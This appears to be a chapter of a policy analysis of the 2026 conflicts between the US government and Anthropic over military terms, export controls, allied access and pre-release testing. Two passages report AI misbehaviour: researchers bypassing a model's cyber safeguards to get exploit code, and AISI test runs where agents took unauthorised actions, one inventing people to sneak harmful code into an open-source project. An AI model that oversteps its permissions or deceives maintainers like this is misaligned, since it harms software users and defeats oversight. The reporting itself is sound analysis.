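By February 2026 officials were complaining about Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use. A senior Pentagon official promised to make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On 27 February Trump and Hegseth combined this complaint with an attack on the company's politics. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" but named no country that had gained from the betrayal. He called its position "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and said the Pentagon would move to "a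 better and more patriotic service".

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons at greater length in a memo dated 2 March. In the passage the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, he wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. He also complained that the company had claimed an approval role in military operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned how the military used its technology during active operations. Hegseth then notified Congress. Tiron, in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, quotes the notice's finding that "restrictions on the use of its products and services introduces national security risks".

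The Pentagon raised concerns about Anthropic's foreign employees only once the matter was in court. According to JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic used "a large number of foreign nationals to build and support its LLM products". Many came from China, and the Pentagon said the danger would increase if they complied with China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to assist state intelligence work.

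JBizNews adds that other American developers may have similar risks, but that their security practices and record of trustworthy behaviour help reduce them. If that is the Pentagon's reasoning, it worries about foreign staff at Anthropic largely because it already distrusts Anthropic. A Pentagon agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and such a review presumably covers foreign influence. By August the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other developer's, leaving "trust" as the only difference.

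A different complaint accompanied the export controls in June. A senior administration official blamed the controls on how Anthropic had responded to concerns about Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

| Accusation | Ideology or public criticism | Refusal of military terms | Recklessness | Foreign staff | Foreign government ties |
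|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, October 2025 | Yes | | | | |
| Senior Pentagon official, February 2026 | | Yes | | | |
| Trump, 27 February | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Michael's memo, 2 March | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Hegseth's notice to Congress, March | | Yes | | | |
| Pentagon court filing, after the lawsuit began | | | | Yes | |
| Senior administration official, June | | | Yes | | |

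Five of the eight public accusations concern the refusal of military terms, four concern ideology or public criticism, and none, as published, is an objection to a tie with a foreign government. One mentions China, as a threat working through Anthropic's employees. The closest to an exception is the reported complaint about SK Telecom's access to Mythos, but that concerned a company's alleged links with China, not Anthropic's relations with the South Korean government. Eight accusations are a small sample, and officials may have said more in private.

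The absence is still informative because of the kind of law Hegseth used. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions attributed the sabotage that section 3252 covers to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Duffy writes that Congress designed both of the statutes Hegseth relied on for foreign threats, such as the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and the Russian firm Kaspersky. A suspicious link with a foreign government would have been the most useful evidence the Pentagon could produce. Anthropic's memorandum with Britain had been public for a year, but the Pentagon apparently didn't use it against the company.

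The most likely explanation is that officials didn't regard a modest agreement with a close ally as disloyal. They might think differently about a developer that moved a third of its computing power abroad. But Anthropic was called unpatriotic without doing anything of the kind, so a developer can't count on avoiding the charge by keeping its computing power at home.

### Anthropic's displays of loyalty

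Anthropic answered these accusations by stressing its ties to the United States. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei listed the company's federal contracts, its support for Trump's AI action plan and its hiring of former Trump officials. He also quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly, Axios reports. According to Fox News, he said Anthropic wanted "to maintain America's lead in AI".

The company made much the same argument after Hegseth's announcement. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic called itself the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks and said it had supported "American warfighters since June 2024". It added that the government had historically reserved such designations for US adversaries. The statement mentions no foreign partner. Anthropic might have brought up its ties with allies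 if it had thought they would impress the administration.

Anthropic's most expensive display of loyalty, and a more convincing one than quoting the vice president, was to stop serving companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Josh Hodges told Fox News that Anthropic had given up "hundreds of millions in revenue" by doing so and was "putting America first". The figure is his own, and he is hardly a neutral source, since he sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

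None of this prevented the designation, perhaps partly because officials wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms and stop criticising the administration, not to prove that it preferred America to China. Fox News' evidence on whether the company was "woke" is about American party politics: staff who had worked for Democrats, Amodei's reported support for Kamala Harris, and a 2018 post in which he called Trump a threat to the rule of law. Fox also lists Republicans on Anthropic's staff, advisory council and board, but their presence evidently didn't settle the matter. Amodei made things harder for himself with a leaked memo in which he reportedly suggested that the administration was retaliating because Anthropic had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". He later apologised for the memo.

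Anthropic's hostility to China helps it present its agreements with Britain and South Korea as cooperation among allies, which gives American officials less reason to resent them. But ruling out America's rivals as partners also limits how useful those agreements are as a hedge, because the remaining governments depend on Washington.

A developer that displays loyalty to its own state can also lose customers abroad. Duffy argues that the United States can't lead the world in a technology built by private companies unless others trust that those companies are free from government influence. A French ministry that reads about Anthropic's service to American warfighters may reasonably wonder whose side the company would take in a dispute between the United States and France.

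### Answers to the charge

Defenders of foreign ties can point out that many of the partners are democracies, though OpenAI's largest foreign partner in this account, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. British and Australian ministers answer to parliaments, so a developer that works with them hasn't put itself beyond the reach of elected governments. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks only Washington can check AI companies' power, but it doesn't answer Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives", because British voters have no more right than Amodei to decide how American forces use Claude. A company that hears what several elected governments want and then chooses which to satisfy has also kept the final decision for itself.

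Anthropic argued that it had only declined a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed, reasoning that a supplier doesn't become an adversary of the United States by "stubbornly" insisting on its terms, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. This seems to be the strongest answer to the February accusations. It is weaker if the Pentagon has no other supplier, since the only company able to supply a vital defence would hold real power over the country even if it never broke a law.

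A developer can decline a government contract, but it must obey export controls whether or not it sells to the government. The freedom to decline also didn't fully protect Anthropic in supplying the military. The Washington appeals court upheld the other designation, and Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court, found that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

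The third answer is that officials can use patriotism to punish people who disagree with them. There is good evidence that this happened to Anthropic. A defence official who manages information security called the designation "ideological", according to Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026). Gizmodo's *Trump Says US Is Cutting Off Anthropic* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, suspected a pretext for steering contracts to a favoured supplier. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* quotes the California judge, Rita Lin, calling the punishment in March "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But Karen Henderson, a judge who later dissented from the Washington court's decision, told the lawyers at the hearing that she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting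 in court arguments* (2026).

Michael's own conduct is perhaps the most telling evidence against the charge of disloyalty. On 4 March, two days after his memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". It is hard to believe he thought he was dealing with a saboteur.

But an official with a bad motive may still be right to worry about security, because a model's weights are easier to steal when there are five copies instead of one. The legal protection is also narrower than it looks. Lin ruled for Anthropic on free speech grounds because the government had punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public. A data centre in Canada isn't speech, so a developer punished for building one would need a different defence.

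## Whether foreign support changed American decisions in 2026

The US government took two actions against Anthropic in 2026. The supply-chain designation of March was still in force in late November, whereas the export restriction of June lasted 18 days. If the protection view is right, governments that used or tested Anthropic's models should have objected, and their objections should have led American officials to act more mildly or change their minds sooner. An ally might also have won a smaller concession, such as an exception for its own citizens.

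### The designation and the two lawsuits

The designation came after Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful use" of Claude unless it could keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* puts the company's Pentagon contract at $200 million, a small sum for a developer of its size. In his formal determination, Hegseth cited an "urgent national security interest" in acting at once.

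Anthropic won its lawsuit in California and lost the one in Washington, where the judges had to decide whether a supplier must intend harm before the government can call it a risk. The statute in the Washington case covers the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the whole list referred to malicious acts. Judge Katsas held that a company manipulates its model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

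Under Katsas's reading, the law covers only what a supplier has done to its product, so a foreign partner could contribute little. British testers have worked with Anthropic's researchers for years and could have vouched for the company's good faith, but good faith is irrelevant under that reading. An ally's testimony would have been more relevant in California, where the statute required an adversary.

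On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is a little more cautious. It considers such requests generally unlikely to succeed, but thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

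The California court has issued a permanent injunction, but defence contractors still have to comply with the separate FASCSA designation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

Pentagon officials have not softened their position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. His reason, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), was that Anthropic's terms of service rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He made much the same complaint about contract terms in March.

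### What foreign governments did about the designation

Foreign governments sometimes file briefs in American courts as outsiders with an interest in a case, but press reports mention none that did so on Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Seventeen former American national security officials, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, filed in support of the company, as did Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump filed in support of the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

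Anthropic's American supporters also argued that punishing the company would weaken the United States. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes the brief by the seventeen officials. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, and called this order of events "the hallmark of pretext". They also warned that the ruling could deprive the US government of advanced AI while it competes with China. A brief from the British or South Korean government might have distracted from this argument about American interests, which is one reason a foreign government that wanted to help could have decided to stay out of the dispute.

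A simpler explanation is that the designation did other countries almost no harm. A British hospital could use Claude in April just as it had in February. Allied governments therefore had no loss of their own to complain about, and Britain saw an opportunity. The invitation from London's mayor and the technology department's proposals offered Anthropic more room to grow in Britain, but as reported, neither included a request to Washington.

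Foreign business may still have helped the company withstand the punishment. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to the Romanian daily Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In March, Leicht thought the designation could seriously hurt Anthropic's plans to go public. But Adevărul also reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, a record for a public offering. Investors were presumably counting on customers outside the Pentagon, many of whom are abroad. Any such help came from ordinary foreign sales, which would have existed without any memorandum.

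American policy meanwhile moved further toward the Pentagon's position. On 5 June a national security directive told government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published by Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute. Some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the Anthropic case. If so, three months of litigation and foreign interest in the company had led the administration to extend its demand to AI companies in general.

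### Eighteen days in June

The second dispute began with a research report from Amazon. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer networks. Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials.

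Axios' *Scoop* quotes an administration official who said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, describes tense calls between Dario Amodei and officials including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. One official called the export controls "a last resort".

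Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied.

| Date in 2026 | Washington and Anthropic | Other governments, companies and experts |
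|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for all users | |
| 13–14 June | Anthropic sends technical staff to Washington | Britain lobbies the White House, and Carney urges countries to diversify |
| 15 June | Talks at the Commerce Department end without a change | Lutnick joins the talks from the G7 summit in France |
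| Within a week of the order | | Cybersecurity experts publish an open letter |
| 23 June | | Legion Legaltech sues over the order |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 | |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |

Mythos 5 took longer to return than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including international ones. So foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after Lutnick wrote that exporting it no longer needed a licence.

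### What the allies asked for

Britain made the most direct attempt to change the order. Keir Starmer's government spent the first weekend pressing the White House to restore British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Someone close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of an exemption. That remark comes from a single unnamed source, so it may have been blunter than anything American diplomats told Downing Street. Starmer was expected to raise the matter with Trump at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, but British officials privately acknowledged that Washington was reluctant to grant exemptions.

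The refusal probably had more to do with the order's purpose than with Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the administration had not originally intended to target Britain or Europe. It wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them. Export law may have been the quickest way to force a withdrawal, since the June executive order on testing was voluntary and avoided any licensing system. A British exemption would have put one of the models back on sale before the assessment was finished.

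If that account is right, the foreign customers were a means of putting pressure on the company. This fits poorly with the protection view, which holds that foreign customers make the host state hesitate to act against the company.

Britain was also asking only for its own exemption, while Anthropic needed the whole order lifted. An exemption would have helped Anthropic by reopening one foreign market, but it would also have given the American ally with the closest ties to the company less reason to keep complaining. If Canada, France and Japan had then obtained exemptions too, the remaining restriction would have fallen on countries with less influence in Washington. Anthropic therefore had a better chance of getting the whole order lifted if its most powerful foreign customers couldn't make separate deals.

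Canada didn't defend Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Carney as saying on 14 June, "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation". Carney blamed over-reliance on a few models and said countries should build their own and diversify. At the summit he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because many institutions depended on the same supplier.

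The European Commission came closer to protesting. It said that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting. The EU had a particular reason to be annoyed. Chatham House notes that Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order took that access away within days.

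Governments at the G7 also tried to negotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. This was more ambitious than an exemption, since it would have set a rule for later models too. When Commerce eased the restriction on 26 June, it used the idea of trusted organisations, but all of them were American.

None of these governments is reported to have threatened the United States with a penalty, such as tariffs, a procurement ban or an end to cooperation on testing. Leicht argued that allies can restrain America only if they hold something it wants. In June the allies made requests, raised objections and made their own plans, but they had little to withhold.

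### Why Commerce lifted the controls

Lutnick gave Anthropic's cooperation as the reason for lifting the restrictions. In a letter of 30 June, he wrote that the company had agreed "to proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). In a public post the same day, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He mentioned no ally in either passage.

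Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The classifier dealt with the exact weakness that had alarmed officials, which makes Lutnick's explanation credible, but it is less clear how much danger it removed. Anthropic says that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model that was already on sale. If that is true, attackers gained almost nothing from the flaw, so fixing it removed little danger.

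Perhaps officials judged the danger differently. They may also have cared about the company's attitude as much as the flaw, since Anthropic had refused to pause the release when they asked. The commitments in Lutnick's letter fit this second possibility, because most are promises to cooperate and are hard to measure. Anthropic was already testing its models with CAISI, so a promise to "work diligently" with the government required little more of it. But the promise would have let both sides end the dispute without admitting a mistake.

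Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further than the letter. The company offered designated American agencies expanded early access to models that matter for national security and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for government testing, and its threat reports before publication. The dispute therefore ended with Anthropic more closely tied to the US government than before.

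The administration may also have planned a short restriction from the start. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen "in the next few weeks". The official said this before any of the reported lobbying by allies, and the forecast was roughly right, since the controls ended two and a half weeks after they began. No official has confirmed that the government finished the security work. Allied protest can explain the end of the controls only if they would otherwise have lasted longer, and the only public estimate suggests that they would not have.

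American companies and security experts had better access to officials than foreign governments did. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, had signed the open letter by the time The Next Web reported on it. They argued that the order made it harder to find and fix software flaws, and that a comparable Chinese model, Kimi 2.7, remained freely available. Amazon, whose report had set off the dispute, helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. Even Sam Altman, a competitor of Anthropic, wrote that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

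The partial easing on 26 June fits this kind of pressure fairly well. The experts had asked the government to give network defenders their tools back, and the first users to regain Mythos 5 were selected American organisations. But people at foreign companies such as Mercedes-Benz also signed the experts' letter, and officials never said it had influenced them.

Doubts about whether using a model counts as an export may also have contributed to the decision to lift the order. Lifting it a week after Legion Legaltech sued made a court ruling on that question less likely and left officials free to claim the same power again. Avoiding a ruling is a plausible motive for any government with a doubtful legal theory, but there is no direct evidence that it was Lutnick's motive.

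Allied protest could have influenced the decision through concern about American exports, though no one in the administration has said so publicly. The official who spoke to Axios said that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry", and Lutnick's phrase about American leadership suggests the same concern. Officials who want the world to buy American AI might well have noticed that the Canadian prime minister was telling people to look elsewhere. In that case foreign reactions mattered as information about the market, even though American officials rejected Britain's one specific request.

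The way the controls ended also counts against a large role for allies. If protest from London or Brussels had driven the easing on 26 June, allied testers or network defenders should have been among the first to get Mythos 5 back, but they weren't. The lifting on 30 June covered every country, but officials had already indicated that any rollback would probably be global, and Fable 5 is a commercial product with customers everywhere.

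In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the government had approved, Gold reports. OpenAI had larger foreign projects than Anthropic, including the data centre in Abu Dhabi, and good relations with Washington, with no comparable quarrel with the administration, but neither advantage prevented the restriction. OpenAI agreed to the request, while saying that this shouldn't become the long-term default. Unlike Anthropic, which refused a request and received an order, it kept control of the announcement.

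The undertakings and the administration's own timetable therefore explain the reversal best. Pressure from American companies probably made it easier, and worries about exports may have too. There is least evidence that allied protest played a part, although an official influenced by it would have had little reason to say so.

### The host state's reach in each dispute

The inequality from the protection case, c > p(D + kF), assumes that punishment destroys all of the domestic business, D. Neither punishment in 2026 was designed to do that. The designation affected defence work, and the June order was aimed at foreigners. A more general version replaces D with aD, where a is the share of domestic business that a particular punishment removes:

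c > p(aD + kF)

The table below uses the same invented numbers as before, with a 50 per cent chance of punishment, total business of 100 and a compliance cost of 30. Under its assumptions, the designation removes a quarter of domestic business and the export order covers all of the developer's models. The table leaves out foreigners living in the United States.

| Punishment | Domestic share lost (a) | Foreign share lost (k) | Expected loss with 80 at home and 20 abroad | Expected loss with 50 at home and 50 abroad |
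|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Export order as Commerce wrote it | 0 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Export order as it worked in practice | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

A developer that moves business abroad reduces its expected loss from a designation under one American law but increases its expected loss from an export order under another. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on which law officials are more likely to use, and in 2026 they used both within four months.

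The first row also suggests why Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in February. If a punishment removes only a quarter of domestic business, the developer in the example would refuse without a foreign hedge, even with most of its customers at home. The real share was probably much smaller if the designation covered only defence work. Hegseth's first announcement threatened far more, so refusing took more courage than the final designation suggests.

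The last row is closer to what happened in June, because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans and lost the American market for Fable 5 as well. The order had also already imposed the punishment, so p equals 1 and the expected loss in the last row is 100. Cooperating, with a loss of 30, is clearly better. The real loss was smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. But a company preparing to go public could hardly leave its newest product off the market for long.

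This suggests that a developer could protect itself by verifying nationality, which Anthropic was unable to do. In the example, that ability would move the developer from the last row to the middle one and reduce its expected loss from 50 to 10 with most of its business at home. No foreign tie in the example reduces the loss as much. But identity checks would intrude on users' privacy, and they wouldn't have given foreign employees access.

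Reliable checks might also have made the order last longer. The shutdown cut off Americans too, so American businesses had their own reason to want it to end. If the checks had let them keep using Fable 5 while British and Canadian customers waited, foreign governments would have been almost alone in complaining. Judging by the British request, that is not a strong position for an ally or for a developer that depends on one.

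The two disputes also show a difficulty for any developer that hopes for allied support. The designation gave the US government almost no power over foreign customers, so allied governments had no reason to object. They did object in June, when it had full power over the two models, but by then the developer needed an agreement with Washington and was already negotiating one.

### Slower effects

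The British and Canadian responses may matter more over several years than they did in June. The shutdown gave allied governments a reason to spend money on their own AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain" that week, and that the country needed more sovereign capability. Peter Kyle, the business secretary, called for faster innovation at home.

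Not all of the activity that followed was new. Britain had set up its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund before the order, and investors were already raising a separate £1 billion for British AI infrastructure, though the order strengthened the case for both. In August the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British ministries, commissioned an urgent assessment of what would happen if the country lost access to the newest models, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised by Minval Politika. That request is better evidence that the government's view had changed, because it suggests officials thought access could be lost again.

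Chatham House thinks the disruption could produce new coalitions, and urges middle powers to cooperate on building AI with limited resources. Such a coalition might eventually make American officials hesitate over restrictions, because these would send customers to a real competitor. But Britain's fund is less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Sums of that size can pay for specialised models and some computing power, but are unlikely to produce a replacement for a frontier developer soon.

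By the autumn, the Trump administration showed no sign of hesitation. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that in September the administration asked the two companies not to give AISI new models before American officials had reviewed them. Andy Burnham, who had by then succeeded Starmer, was promoting common global standards for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

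If allied spending does succeed, Anthropic may not benefit. A British hospital that lost Fable 5 without warning has a reason to keep a second supplier, whether British, French or Chinese, even if it thinks Anthropic behaved well.

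## When two governments want different things from one developer

A developer has little choice about obeying an export order, because disobeying it is a crime. But governments mostly make requests of developers, which a company can lawfully refuse. In the autumn of 2026, the American and British governments both wanted to examine the same new models before release, and the Americans wanted to go first. Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with both governments.

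### Mythos 5.1

The British government had grown used to getting access to AI models before release. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Government researchers had also worked with unfinished versions of Anthropic's models and safeguards, and the company changed its safeguards in response to their findings.

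On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the *Financial Times*' claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. OpenAI released its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the same week, but gave it to AISI first. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 soon afterwards, following months of talks.

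| Anthropic model | AISI | European agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tested it and published the results | Germany's cyber agency had talks but no access |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Had it before release | ENISA began testing it in September |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Did not have it before release | ENISA had only the older model |

Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so it treated Britain no worse than other countries. But Britain lost its advantage over the EU, because neither had access to the newest model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* recounts that Politico spoke to officials from eight European cyber agencies in April, and only Germany's agency confirmed that it was even talking to Anthropic about Mythos.

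AISI had a particular reason to want to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, it had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes one agent that tried to slip harmful code into a public open-source project, using invented people to win the maintainer's approval. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the runs don't represent ordinary use. Anthropic says that severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80 per cent of its own simulated runs with Mythos 5 to about 30 per cent with Mythos 5.1. With early access, AISI could have checked that claim before launch.

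British officials suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Anthropic's announcement said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1. In August, CNBC had reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was deciding who could use the most powerful models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, now needed official approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

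Astra is the main difficulty for this explanation, since American officials who wanted to keep frontier models from British testers would have had as much reason to withhold that one. They may have finished reviewing Astra but not Mythos 5.1, though nobody has said so. Ticong notes that AISI had also been able to test Mythos 5 while Anthropic was restricting it to selected American organisations. Anthropic may instead have been cautious after the August incidents, when it paused some external cyber evaluations. But the *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations did get Mythos 5.1, so caution alone doesn't explain why British testers didn't. American pressure remains plausible, but neither Anthropic nor the US government has confirmed it.

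### The American first look

Much of this stems from an executive order that the White House published on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks developers to show "covered models" to the US government before any other trusted partner. Because the threshold for coverage is classified, an allied government can't work out in advance which models the US government will ask to see first. RUSI notes that the order came out on the same day Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos, partly to benefit European organisations.

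Under the main terms described in University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, developers share a model with the government, which promises not to turn the process into a licensing regime, 30 days before its wider release. At the end of June, OpenAI's executives said no such process existed yet, although the government was already asking the company to stagger its release of GPT-5.6.

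Officials met technology leaders in early August to settle the details of the review. It applies only to closed models, whose developers keep tight control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download is exempt, which seems odd for a security policy. The developers most exposed to the review are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three that also have testing ties abroad.

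A company can refuse a voluntary review, but Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and Anthropic had already seen the Commerce Department impose them.

If one government gets exclusive first access to a model, the others have to wait. Suppose the Americans take the full 30 days, and AISI and a third government need 10 days each. The developer could launch on day 30 if all three tested at the same time, but not until day 50 if they tested in turn. A developer that expects to earn $5 million a day from the new model would lose $100 million by waiting for both allies, so it will be tempted to launch on day 30 and let them test afterwards. The American review could therefore end most allied pre-release testing, even if no one forbids it.

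The government that gets access to a model first can also strengthen its defences sooner. If the United States has first access and the model finds a flaw in software that American agencies and British hospitals both use, the agencies can repair their systems weeks before the hospitals. American officials could tell Britain about the flaw without sharing the model, but Britain would be relying on them to do so.

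### The September request

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In June, the same office was one of two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026).

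A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added, "Because they're American companies", and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The British government said in its statement, more or less, that the flaws these models find also affect systems outside the United States.

The timing was awkward for Britain. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to these launches. On the same day Andy Burnham met Trump in New York, during a trip in which he promoted AISI for a leading role in AI safety. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary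 committee that the institute could still test "a range of models" representing major jumps in ability. That claim is much weaker than the one the minister had made in June.

Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, citing its handling of Mythos 5.1. That inference may be wrong, because it's unclear from these reports whether the request came before Anthropic released that model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI had given Astra to AISI only weeks earlier, but its response to the request isn't public.

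On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed itself and that American developers could again give models to AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) called this a softer stance on international safety work. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said "the conversations we've had" made him confident that Britain would be able to test them.

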